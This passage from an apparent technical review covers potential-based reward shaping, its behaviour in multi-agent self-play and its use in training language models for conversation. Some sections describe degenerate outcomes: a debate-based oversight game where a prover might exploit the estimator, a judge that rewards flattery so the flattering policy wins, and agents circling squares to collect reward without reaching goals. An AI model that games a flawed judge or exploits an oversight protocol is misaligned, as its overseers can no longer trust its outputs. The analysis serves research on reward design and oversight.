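This is the learner's current estimate for the best action in the state, multiplied by a constant η. The attraction is that no one has to design a potential by hand. Adamczyk and colleagues do not rely on the 2012 theorem for their guarantee. They point out that their potential changes with each training update and not with each step of the task, and they give their own proof for a learner that keeps a table of values. If η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), the estimates converge to

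Q_∞(s, a) = Q(s, a) − [η/(1 + η)] · V(s)

where Q and V are the best achievable values without shaping. The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.05, two actions worth 5 and 4 both lose about 0.24 and end up at 4.76 and 3.76.

A potential built from the learner's own estimates can therefore leave the best policy of the original task unchanged, but this required a separate proof, which covers only a narrow range of η. The upper limit for η is about 0.053 when γ is 0.9 and 0.005 when γ is 0.99. It falls to zero as γ approaches 1, so the proof covers no positive η in an undiscounted game like the one in the table.

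Adamczyk and colleagues tested values of η from 0.5 to 10 on 40 Atari games, and about 2 worked best overall. The guarantee does not apply to the settings that improved learning speed, though the improvement suggests that some values outside the proven range work. Their game-by-game comparison also favors the method, because for each game it uses whichever of six non-zero values scored best over five runs.

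Bahrpeyma is right on the narrow point that the 2012 theorem does not establish invariance in the original task when the potential depends on the learner. Müller and Kudenko are more careful in practice than their general statement suggests. They set the potential to zero in final states and recompute all the stored shaping rewards each time they revise the potential, so the learner always trains on one consistent potential. No one has proved that the learner reaches the best policy if the revisions never stop.

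### Fading the advice or correcting it

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler way to use arbitrary advice, called policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). It leaves the reward alone. The learner estimates the value Q of each action from the task reward, and separately estimates H, the total advice reward that the action will bring in the long run. It then chooses the action with the highest

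Q(s, a) + ξ H(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls linearly to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that the advice has no effect, so the learner can converge to the best policy for the task. Bansal and colleagues faded out their exploration reward in a similar way, but they mixed it into the reward itself, whereas in PIES the advice affects the learner's choices without entering its estimates of the task reward.

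PIES found the shortest route in the four-square grid despite the misleading advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unaided learner in a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task. In the small grid, however, Behboudian and colleagues set the length of the fade to suit the advice, using 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer can't do this without knowing how good the advice is.

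Fading also assumes that the learner can eventually do without the extra reward. Forbes and colleagues tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game whose rewards are so rare that learners usually need a bonus for exploring. Their baseline was random network distillation (RND), which gives a bonus for unfamiliar states and can change the best policy. They adapted PIES to fade this bonus to zero halfway through training. The learner did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

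Methods that add the bonus and subtract it later did no better. One of them subtracts everything at the end of the episode, and its learner never scored a point. The cause was discounting, which means that a penalty N − 1 steps later has to be 1/γ^{N−1} times as large to cancel a bonus given at the start. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 requires a final penalty of about 23,000. A version that subtracted each bonus one step later avoided such large penalties but still scored significantly worse than RND.

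Forbes and colleagues therefore developed action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which corrects the bonus during training and does not require it to cancel. It needs separate value estimates for the task reward (E) and for the bonus (I). For a bonus F, the program first calculates

D = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F

and then adds a correction to the bonus:

- min(0, D − ε) if the action is worse than expected on the task reward, that is, if Q_E < V_E
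- max(0, D) otherwise

where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose the expected task return is 5, an action is worth only 4, and it earns a bonus of 3. If no other bonuses are expected, the action looks worth 7. D is 5 − 4 − 3 = −2, so the correction lowers the bonus to just under 1 and the total to just under 5. The action remains worse than expected. If an action worth 6 carried a penalty of 3, the correction would reduce the penalty to 1 and bring the total up to 5. Bonuses that do not put an action on the wrong side of the line stay as they are.

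The proof that this preserves the best policies depends on accurate value estimates. It also assumes that training does not settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly increase the combined reward. Estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version, ADOPES, that phases the correction in gradually. All the versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than RND, but they report a statistically significant difference only for ADOPES (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each method). This is modest evidence from one game. ADOPS as it stands could not work with GRPO, because GRPO has no value function.

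### Learning speed and unfinished training

Policy invariance does not make learning faster. Suppose one learner receives a potential-based shaping term and starts with all its estimates at zero, while another receives only the task reward but starts with its estimate for every action in state s at Φ(s). Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, given the same experience, both make the same updates, so the second learner's estimates stay exactly Φ(s) above the first's. If both choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, they also behave identically.

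A potential therefore helps or harms learning as much as an equally good or bad first guess would. This result applies to learners that keep a table of values, and a language model has no such table to fill in beforehand. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) also calls the conditions under which shaping and a first guess affect learning equally unrealistically strict. An algorithm that uses only a rollout's total reward, as GRPO does in its basic form, would gain nothing from the shaping terms in the ten-point game, because they add up to zero.

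Even a perfect potential may not speed up learning much. In a 25-by-25 grid, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the true value of each state as its potential. The best actions then have a shaped value of zero, and all others have a value below zero. If the learner's estimates all start at zero, it cannot tell the best action from one it has not tried, so it has to try the bad ones to rule them out. If the estimates start slightly below zero, the estimate for the first good action it tries rises above the others. Learning speed therefore depended on the starting estimates, which play no part in the theorem.

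Bahrpeyma cites a 2022 analysis by Gupta and colleagues, who proved that certain shaping terms reduce the experience a novelty-seeking learner needs. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, tried to make any shaping term useful by learning a weight for it in each state and for each action. They adjusted the weights to increase the task reward, and in simulated control tasks the learner could ignore harmful shaping or even benefit from it. The weighted term is generally not a difference of potentials, so it isn't guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged.

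Policy invariance also does not ensure good behaviour before training converges. In the ten-point game, A receives +2 for each of its first two moves and −4 for its last. A learner that estimates values from one step to the next may learn about the early rewards well before it connects those moves with the later penalty. Until then, it can overvalue concessions that narrow the gap, even when holding firm would bring a better deal. More training should correct this, but a designer with a fixed budget may have to stop before it does.

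## Shaping rewards when both players are learning

Ng, Harada and Russell proved their theorem for one learner in a task whose rules stay the same. In the ten-point game, B's behaviour is part of A's task. Holding out for 6 is best for A if B accepts any share of at least 4, but gets A nothing if B insists on 5. A's best strategy therefore depends on B's. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner in a game faces an ordinary single-player problem if the other players' policies are frozen, but not if they are learning too, as B is in self-play.

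The usual substitute for a best strategy is a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others. A designer who adds a shaping term therefore needs to know whether it changes the game's equilibria.

### Why the equilibria stay the same

The standard model is a stochastic game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, probabilities for the next state that depend on everyone's actions, and a separate reward for each player. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of such a game unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, gave a different proof and also proved a converse.

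Each player i can have its own potential Φ_i, which is zero when the game ends. The player's shaping term is

F_i(s, s′) = γΦ_i(s′) − Φ_i(s)

Suppose every player except i keeps its strategy. Player i then faces a single-player task, and its shaping terms cancel as they do for a lone learner. If π_i is its strategy and π_−i stands for everyone else's, its expected payoff with shaping is

U′_i(π_i, π_−i) = U_i(π_i, π_−i) − Φ_i(s_0)

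If the player switches to another strategy ρ_i, it gains

U′_i(ρ_i, π_−i) − U′_i(π_i, π_−i) = U_i(ρ_i, π_−i) − U_i(π_i, π_−i)

The constant Φ_i(s_0) cancels, so switching strategies changes player i's payoff by the same amount as it did before shaping. Shaping therefore neither removes nor creates equilibria. The other players' shaping terms do not enter player i's payoff, so the designer can shape one player or all of them, with the same potential or different ones.

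In the ten-point game without discounting, suppose B accepts any share of at least 4 and A's potential at the start is 2. Without shaping, A gets 0 by insisting on 7, 6 by insisting on 6, and 5 by settling for 5. Shaping lowers each of these values by 2, to −2, 4 and 3. A still loses 1 point by settling for 5 instead of 6, and 6 points by insisting on 7.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that their result for changing potentials covers equilibria too.

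Conversely, any shaping that is not potential-based can change the equilibria of some game. To prove this, Lu and colleagues constructed a game in which one player can go straight to the end or take a detour. Suppose the shaping adds 1 more in total on the detour than on the direct route. They set the task reward at 0.5 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, so shaping turns the direct route's advantage of 0.5 into a disadvantage of 0.5. The other players' actions have no effect in this game, so it is effectively a single-player counterexample.

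### Keeping a zero-sum game zero-sum

In a zero-sum game the two players' rewards add up to zero at every step. Shaping preserves this exactly if the players have opposite potentials, Φ_2 = −Φ_1, because then

F_1 + F_2 = γ[Φ_1(s′) + Φ_2(s′)] − [Φ_1(s) + Φ_2(s)] = 0

If a chess designer uses each side's lead in material as its potential, the two players' rewards add up to zero at every step. When White is a knight ahead, for example, White's potential is 3 and Black's is −3. But a designer who wants lively games might give both players a high potential in open positions. The equilibria would stay the same, because the theorem holds for any potentials. The rewards at single steps would no longer add up to zero, but over a whole undiscounted game the players' payoffs would add up to the constant −Φ_1(s_0) − Φ_2(s_0), which neither player can influence.

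Shaping can cause errors in training code that keeps one value estimate for player 1 and negates it for player 2. Lu and colleagues showed that shaping lowers each player's value in a state by that player's potential. If the unshaped values are V for player 1 and −V for player 2, the correct shaped values are V − Φ_1 and −V − Φ_2. Negating player 1's shaped value gives −V + Φ_1, which is too high for player 2 by Φ_1 + Φ_2.

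The error can change which move the program prefers. Suppose player 2 can move to position X, worth 0.2 to player 1, or to Y, worth 0.1. Player 2 should choose Y. Both players have a potential of 0.3 in X and 0 elsewhere, and there is no discounting.

| For player 2 | Move to X | Move to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value without shaping | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Shaping term for the move | +0.3 | 0 |
| Correct shaped value of the new position | −0.5 | −0.1 |
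| Correct total | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Value from flipping player 1's sign | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total with the flipped value | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The program chooses X because it has in effect counted the bonus twice and never subtracted it. If player 2's potential in X were −0.3, its shaping term would also be −0.3, and the flipped value would give the correct total of −0.2. Keeping a separate estimate for each role also solves the problem for any choice of potentials.

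In a game with alternating turns, the two players' shaping terms must also cover the same steps. If the code rewards each player only for changes in potential between its own turns, A's terms start from the position on turn 1 and B's from the position on turn 2. Even with opposite potentials, the sum of the two players' shaping terms then differs from zero by the change in potential between those two positions.

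### Rewards that change the game

Potential-based shaping cannot remove a bad equilibrium, so a designer who wants to remove one has to change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma below, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect and receive 1. The last column shows the effect of giving each player the sum of both payoffs.

| Choices | Own payoffs | Sum paid to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
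| Player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects | 0, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

With the sum, a player facing a cooperator gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. A player facing a defector gets 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is now the only equilibrium. No potential could have done this, because in a one-move game it would subtract the same amount from a player's payoff in all four rows.

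Suppose rewards are only partly shared, so that each player receives its own payoff plus λ times the other's, as in the negotiation experiments of Liao and colleagues. Cooperating is better against a defector once λ exceeds 1/4, since 5λ is then more than 1 + λ. It is better against a cooperator only once λ exceeds 2/3, since 3 + 3λ must be more than 5. Between these values, the best response is the opposite of what the other player does, so two copies could settle into an equilibrium in which one always cooperates and the other always defects. Raising λ gradually over training would take the learners from a game where defecting is always the better response, through this middle one, to a game where cooperating always is.

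A player trained on the sum of both players' rewards also cooperates with outsiders who defect, which earns it 5 under the training reward but 0 under the original payoffs.

Weighting losses more heavily than wins can also make players in a competitive game passive. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −2 and a timeout scores 0. An evenly matched fight then averages −0.5 for each side, so both prefer to let the clock run out. Wang and Soatto's student project *MiniHedgemony* trained players through self-play in a 20-turn wargame. With the game's own scoring, the players improved steadily over about 50 generations, but extra penalties for losses or for costly actions led to passive play and many timeouts. This is only a small illustration, since training with the penalties never became stable enough for the students to compare strategies.

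Another weakness of a fixed bonus for cooperation is that its effect depends on the size of the task reward. In MATE, an existing method for encouraging cooperation, players exchange tokens of a fixed value x. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this raises the payoff for mutual cooperation to 3 + 2x, lowers the exploiter's to 5 − x and raises the victim's to x. With x = 1, cooperating with a cooperator earns 5, while defecting earns 4. Against a defector, both choices earn 1. If all the original payoffs triple while x stays at 1, cooperating with a cooperator earns 11 and exploiting one earns 14, so defecting against a cooperator is again the better choice.

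*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIVE, a method designed to avoid this mismatch. A player whose result is at least as good as it expected sends its reward to the other player, which replies with its own average reward minus the reward it was sent. The program adds this difference to the sender's reward and subtracts it from the responder's. If one player keeps exploiting the other, earning 5 while the victim earns 0, the difference is −5, so the exploiter ends up with 0 and the victim with 5. Cooperating then earns 3 against a cooperator, where defecting would earn 0, and 5 against a defector, where defecting would earn 1. Cooperating still earns more if every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number.

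They compared DRIVE with MATE and two other incentive methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two versions of a coin-collecting game and a 12-player harvesting game. Each method had 20 runs of 4,000 training rounds. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well in the coin and harvesting games. The researchers then varied the reward scale in four ways:

- a steady rise to five times the original
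- a decay to about 2% of it
- a rise in steps from 10 to 14 times the original
- a fading oscillation that repeatedly came close to zero

The first three had no significant effect on DRIVE, and it recovered quickly from dips during the oscillation. MATE maintained its cooperation only in the harvesting game with the steady rise. Elsewhere it cooperated much less, sometimes less than learners with no incentives.

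The experiment kept MATE's token at 1 throughout, so MATE's failure was largely predictable from the arithmetic. A designer who knew how the scale was changing could adjust the token too. Altmann and colleagues point out that normalizing the returns would not be enough, because it rescales the task reward and the incentive together, so the ratio between them stays wrong. DRIVE also depends on players reporting their rewards honestly, because a player that misreports them can cause others to be penalized unfairly. This is easier to prevent in self-play, where the training program can calculate the differences itself.

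### Which equilibrium self-play reaches

Even when shaping preserves all the equilibria, it can affect which one the players reach. In a two-player zero-sum game this matters little for the score, because every equilibrium has the same expected payoff. But in the ten-point game, 5–5 and 8–2 splits can both be equilibria, and A would much prefer 8–2.

Devlin and Kudenko extended Wiewiora's result to several learners and showed that a fixed potential still has the same effect as a first guess about the value of each state. A single learner recovers from a bad first guess given enough experience, but when several learn together, each player's early choices become part of the others' experience, so the effects can be permanent.

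Suppose A's potential is high in positions where it has asked for 8. A will then often ask for 8 early in training. B repeatedly faces this demand on the last turn and learns that accepting 2 is better than getting nothing. Asking for 8 now earns A 8, so the players settle on that split. Without that potential, A might have begun with even splits, and B would rarely have seen a demand for 8 and might never have learned to accept it. The 8–2 equilibrium exists even without shaping, but shaping changed the players' path through training.

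Potential-based shaping can also help the designer. Devlin and Kudenko cite two earlier applications in which it made learners more likely to reach a higher-value equilibrium. The potential can encode simple advice. In *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, shaping encouraged players in a simulated football exercise to keep a minimum distance from teammates or to take on particular roles. But the benefit depends on the quality of the advice, and the theorem holds even when the advice is bad.

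Without guidance, learners often settle on a safe choice instead of the one with the highest possible payoff. For example, two players might each choose between a joint plan and a safe one. The joint plan gives each player 4 if both choose it, but 0 to a player who chooses it alone. The safe plan always gives 3. Both choosing the joint plan is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the safe plan. If untrained copies choose each plan half the time, the joint plan averages 2 and the safe plan 3, so training moves both players towards the safe plan. Garrido-Merchán describes this as a known tendency of noisy independent learners. A potential could not help in a game this short, because it would shift the payoffs of both plans equally.

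### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

Self-play may also fail to reach any equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If the players take turns switching to the best response to the other's current choice, they cycle forever. Starting from two heads, player 2 switches to tails, player 1 follows, and player 2 goes back to heads. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Some learning rules do better in this game, but Garrido-Merchán points to theorems showing that no rule that adjusts a player's strategy without using the other players' payoffs is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

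Learners can also get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) trained teams of simulated agents to navigate a grid without colliding. Their method, ARMS, replaces the original reward with a learned one. It compares recorded stretches of play and trains a network to give a higher total reward to the stretch that scored better under the original reward.

Abboud and Gal prove that this replacement leaves the equilibria unchanged under strict conditions. For each player, and for any fixed behaviour by the others, the new reward must rank all possible games in the same order as the original. The game's rules must also involve no chance. The proof assumes that the other players' choices are predictable, but the agents in the experiments choose actions at random.

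Chance matters because the order of the payoffs doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose A in the ten-point game can accept 5, or demand 8 with a 50% chance of success and get 0 otherwise. Accepting is better, since the demand is worth only 4 on average. If the payoffs 0, 5 and 8 are replaced with 0, 5 and 20, their order is the same, but the demand is worth 10 on average and is the better choice. The theorem is therefore a motivation for ARMS more than a guarantee about it.

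In the experiments, 8, 16 or 32 agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid in which obstacles filled 30% of the squares. The original reward was 0.01 each time an agent entered a square on its planned route, but agents received the accumulated amount only every 20 steps. Across 10 runs with 16 agents, one version of PPO finished training with an average total of 1,213 without shaping, 1,307 with a potential based on distance to the goal, and 2,156 with ARMS.

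Yet the 16 agents trained with ARMS together reached only about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps on the training map. Many had learned to move back and forth over the same squares, which earned the original reward about half the time. An agent with a clear path would have earned more by following it, so this behaviour was not a best response even under the original reward. Abboud and Gal attribute it to a feedback loop in which the network trained on little besides this movement and so could not learn the value of the alternatives.

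With the setting that encourages exploration raised from 0.023 to 0.35, the same team reached about 8 goals per episode, though results varied widely between tests. On 50 new maps, teams of 16 trained this way had about a third fewer collisions than teams trained without shaping. Goals reached were reported only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether it completed more journeys than the other methods. The figures do show that reward can improve greatly while a team has almost no success at the task.

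*When Debate Fails* is about prover–estimator debate, a game designed to reward honest play at equilibrium. A prover defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. An estimator gives the probability that each claim is true, and the prover chooses one to examine further, ideally where the estimator is most mistaken. This repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a trusted checker to judge. In theory, an honest prover can expect a positive reward and a dishonest one a negative reward, provided that the estimator's probabilities are accurate and small errors in them do not overturn the larger claim.

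In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both the prover and the estimator, which started as separate copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Larger commercial models acted as the checker. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on passages that were often several thousand words long. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per claim. The estimator learned every round from the squared error of its probabilities. The prover learned through GRPO every fifth round, so it had at most 20 updates.

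Neither role clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its errors continued to fluctuate widely. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its policy's measured distance from the original model barely changed. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave similar results, although the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator put nearly every probability close to 50%.

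Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives and gradient training are structurally mismatched, and that small models alone do not explain the failure. Their abstract also describes agents converging to degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator. The measurements support a weaker conclusion. The prover barely moved from its starting point, so it did not converge on an exploit, and the experiment hardly tested whether training could find the honest equilibrium. Small models, few updates and unreliable checking could all have produced the same result, and Guan and Hou acknowledge several of these limitations. They recommend making the checker reliable and training the estimator separately before the two roles learn together. Until someone does this, the experiment shows that their training did not reach the intended equilibrium, but not that gradient training cannot reach it.

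## Why shaping is hard to apply to conversation

In the ten-point game so far, the players have stated their proposals as numbers, and a program could calculate the gap between them. Now suppose they may write anything they like. A has asked for 8 and B has offered it 4. On turn 3, A writes, "I'm sure we can find something that works for both of us." The message could belong to any of these plans:

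| What the message is | What A plans for turn 5 | Gap to B's offer of 4 | Potential (6 minus the gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concession | Take 5 if B offers it | 1 | 5 |
| A stall | Ask for 8 again | 4 | 2 |
| A bluff | Let B raise its offer, then demand 9 | 5 | 1 |

A program that looks only for numbers would leave the potential at 2 in every case. A judge (a model or person whose score of the text serves as a reward) might raise it to 5 in every case because the message sounds friendly.

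Neither mistake affects policy invariance, but both can make the shaping less useful. In conversation, the main difficulty is finding shaping that helps. The invariance guarantee is also somewhat less secure, because the task reward may itself be a judgement, a conversation may stop without ending, the partner may change, and it is unclear what counts as one action.

### The transcript as the state

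The theorem needs a state, which in a conversation can be the whole dialogue so far. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses this state and treats the model's next message as the action. The next state adds that message and the partner's reply to the dialogue. If the partner's policy is fixed, the probability of each reply depends only on what the two have said. The partner may have private facts, such as the lowest share it would accept, but the dialogue contains all the evidence the model has about them.

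Potentials can therefore score transcripts, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the theorem to these potentials under the usual conditions on the discount and the final potential. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which a trained controller directs a language model whose parameters do not change. But the guarantee does not provide a useful score, and the experiments in *HarnessMDP* set the potential to zero throughout and reward only the quality of the final result.

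A transcript only grows, so no state occurs twice in one conversation, and after a few free-form messages hardly any state occurs in two different conversations. This rules out the method that *PGPO* (2026) uses for agent tasks, which estimates potentials by grouping rollouts that pass through the same state and using their outcomes. That method is possible when many rollouts reach the same web page or the same room in a game. Two negotiations that begin with differently worded greetings already have different transcripts, so grouping them would first require a rule for which differences matter.

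### Scoring progress

The ideal potential for a state is the reward the player can expect from that point on. In the numerical game, the gap between proposals is a rough substitute. In free conversation, the expected reward depends on how B takes the message and what A does later, neither of which can be determined from the transcript.

Potential-based shaping keeps its guarantee even when the potential is wrong. Methods lose the guarantee when the reward they add is something other than a difference in potential. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) conflates the two problems. It argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical when the true potentials are unknown, and that practical methods therefore relax the guarantee to make learning easier.

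Some conversations do contain a usable marker of progress. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) trains an agent on pairs of worlds that call for different plans, and the agent has to get its partner to reveal the condition that distinguishes them. The potential can rise when the agent elicits that condition. Because the potential is zero at the start and the end and there is no discounting, the final turn receives the reward for the outcome minus the credit already given. If success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0, and a well-chosen question has already received 0.6, the final turn receives 0.4 for success and -0.6 for failure. In bargaining, the least that B would accept is also worth eliciting, but B has good reason to hide it.

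Shaping is easier to apply to visual tasks. In Müller and Kudenko's robot tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, a camera image shows roughly how far the robot has got. The simulator also records the distance between the object and its target, so they could check how often a vision-language model correctly picked the image closer to the goal. They tested two small models, with 16 billion and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% across seven tasks, while always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. The larger model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, although they showed it every pair in both orders.

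Even with these weak judgements, the robot learned faster with shaping than with the task reward alone in the five tasks where accuracy was above chance. In the other two, shaping made little difference. Müller and Kudenko also tested a method that adds the learned score directly to the reward instead of using it as a potential. This method did about as well in two tasks but kept the robot from learning a good policy in three. These comparisons rest on five training runs per method.

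They then replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. In a door-opening task, shaping clearly sped up learning once 60% of the answers were right. When every answer was wrong, the robot started more slowly but still learned the task.

They kept the potential below 0.9 so that subtracting it at the end could not cancel the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The same concern applies to bargaining. If A closes a deal for 5 points from a state with a potential of 4, its last move earns 1. If the potential were 6, the same move would earn −1, and a learner that looks only one step ahead would treat the deal as a loss.

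A designer could use the same method on transcripts by showing a language model two unfinished negotiations and asking which is going better for A. The answers would make a safe potential, but there would be no recorded distance to check them against. The nearest equivalent is to play each negotiation to the end many times and compare the results. This takes a lot of computation, and the results hold only for the partner's current policy. A half-open drawer is equally close to being open in every round of training, but a friendly message that made B more willing to compromise in round 1 may have no effect once B has learned to ignore it.

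The theorem also doesn't show whether a language model's scores will speed up learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) acknowledges this, and its pilot experiment leaves the question open because it omitted the shaping to save computation.

### The judge as guide and as goal

Suppose a judge overrates A's position by 3 points whenever A has been polite. If the program uses the judge's score as a potential and sets that potential to zero at the end, A gains 3 points for a polite message but loses them by the end of the game, so A's best strategy is the same as it would be without the shaping.

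Many conversations have no points to count. If the aim is to teach or argue well, the task reward is often the judge's score at the end. Suppose a plain-spoken lesson deserves 8 and a flattering one deserves 6, but the judge adds 3 for flattery. The flattering lesson then scores 9 and is better under the task reward. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same constant from both scores, so the flattering lesson stays ahead. Policy invariance means that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged even when the designer's reward is mistaken, so a good potential would only help the model reach the flattering policy sooner.

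Software tasks allow a comparison of reward sources that is rarely possible in conversation, because a program can test the result. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) used different sources of reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model to fix bugs and add features.

| Reward during training | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| No training | 4% |
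| 1 for passing every real test, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Tests written by a judge, CodeRM-8B | 7.2% |
| Tests written by a judge, GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |
| Share of real tests passed | 22% |

The evaluation set had only 25 tasks, so the small differences mean little. The gap between the judges and the share of real tests passed is larger. The all-or-nothing reward was just as trustworthy as the one that worked best, and Wang and Ammanabrolu attribute its failure to how rarely it gave the model any guidance. Someone designing a reward for conversation often has neither a reliable test of the final result nor a measure of partial success like the share of tests passed.

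### Conversations that stop without ending

A conversation can trail off, or the training program may cut it short at a limit on turns or tokens. The designer must then decide whether to treat the cut-off as an ending, where the potential has to be zero.

Setting the potential to zero is correct if the limit is part of the task, as the sixth turn is in the ten-point game. But if the limit is there only to save computation, this treats a negotiation that was going well as a failure. PPO can avoid this by adding its value function's prediction for the missing part. Suppose A could expect 5 points from the cut-off onwards, and the potential there is 4. With shaping, the correct prediction is 5 − 4 = 1. A keeps the 4 it has collected and the program adds 1, which makes 5. Any error in the prediction becomes an error in the reward. Basic GRPO has no such prediction to add.

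Noisy scores cause a different problem. The same judge may give a transcript a 4 the first time and a 6 the second. The potentials cancel exactly if the program gets one score for each state and stores it. If it gets one score when the player reaches a state and another when the player leaves, the difference between them remains in the total. Suppose a conversation has ten intermediate states and each of the 20 scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The total error then has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, which is almost as large as an even split in the ten-point game. If the errors average zero, the best strategy stays the same, but the player needs many more games to find it.

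Routine processing of rewards can also stop the shaping terms from cancelling. Bahrpeyma counts reward normalisation among the parts of modern training that need their own conditions for the guarantee to hold. Dividing all rewards by the same fixed number is harmless, but limiting each shaping term to between −1 and 1 would change A's terms in the earlier example from +2, +2 and −4 to +1, +1 and −1, leaving A with an extra point.

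### Tokens, messages and exchanges

In a board game, the natural unit of action is one move. The unit is less obvious in conversation, because a language model writes one token at a time while its partner responds to complete messages. Lang and colleagues treat a whole message as one action, and their value function makes one prediction per message. Wang and Ammanabrolu also give one reward per turn, on its last token. But their value function makes a prediction at every token, so PPO can assign different advantages to different parts of the message.

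The unit matters for shaping when the learner discounts its rewards. Suppose the program adds a potential of 5 at the end of one message and subtracts it 200 tokens later, at the end of the next. If the learner discounts by 0.999 per token, the subtraction is worth about 4.1 when the 5 is added. The learner keeps about 0.9, and it would keep more by writing a longer message. Using no discount, as in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, avoids this.

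The designer must also decide when to score the transcript. A score taken just after A's message reflects how the judge reads that message. A score taken after B's reply shows some of the message's effect, but also credits A with concessions B would have made anyway. The potentials cancel in both cases, so the choice affects only how clearly the shaping terms show which of A's messages worked.

More frequent rewards do not always help. In text adventure games, Wang and Ammanabrolu compared a reward on completion, after about 10 steps on average, with rewards about every 3 steps and almost every step. The untrained model succeeded 29% of the time. Training with PPO raised this to 41% with the completion reward and 58% with rewards almost every step, but rewards about every 3 steps left it at 29%. With RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others from the same start, the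 success rates were 35%, 55% and 55%, from least to most frequent rewards.

### Rewarding each reply on its own

A designer without a good potential might have a judge score each reply, but Lang and colleagues explain why these scores can mislead. A seller's very high asking price may look like a bad move but be part of a plan that ends in a better sale. A direct answer usually looks more helpful than a question, but if the model lacks necessary information, the question may lead to a better answer. A rater who has not seen the rest of the conversation can hardly tell whether such a move will help.

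A 2024 study used simulated lessons to compare two ways of training a model to teach. One model played the teacher, and another played a student who preferred a certain way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on work. The teacher wasn't told this preference in advance. Some teachers learned from comparisons between two replies at the same point in a lesson, with the judge told to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. Others learned from comparisons between complete lessons. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, then compared the results in 1,000 lessons per pairing.

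| Share of comparisons won | Teacher with 770 million parameters | Teacher with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on single replies, against the starting model | 79% | 71% |
| Trained on whole lessons, against trained on single replies | 55% | 82% |
| Trained on whole lessons through self-play, against trained on single replies | 72% | 95% |

Training on single replies improved the starting model, but training on whole lessons improved it more, especially with the larger teacher. In the self-play method, called Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the model produces two complete lessons from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates which is better. The standard rises as the model improves because the model always competes with its current self. Lang and colleagues prove that a version without neural networks converges to a Nash equilibrium.

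Another comparison tested whether looking ahead would fix the problems with scoring single replies. The program completed the lesson after each of two possible replies, and the judge compared the finished lessons. With a smaller model as the final judge, the teacher trained this way still lost 59% of comparisons with a teacher trained on whole lessons by a similar algorithm. Lang and colleagues suggest that one cause is that the completions show what the old teacher would have done next, so they become less accurate as the teacher learns.

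These results measure agreement with a judge, not what a student learned. Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences used in training, and its instructions were to consider qualities such as clarity and participation, not only whether the student had understood.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in conversations where a model helps a user write a document, produce code or solve a mathematics problem. The reward for a reply is the expected score of the whole conversation if it continues from that reply, estimated by having another model play the user for up to w further turns. The score combines task success, a penalty for the amount of text and a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

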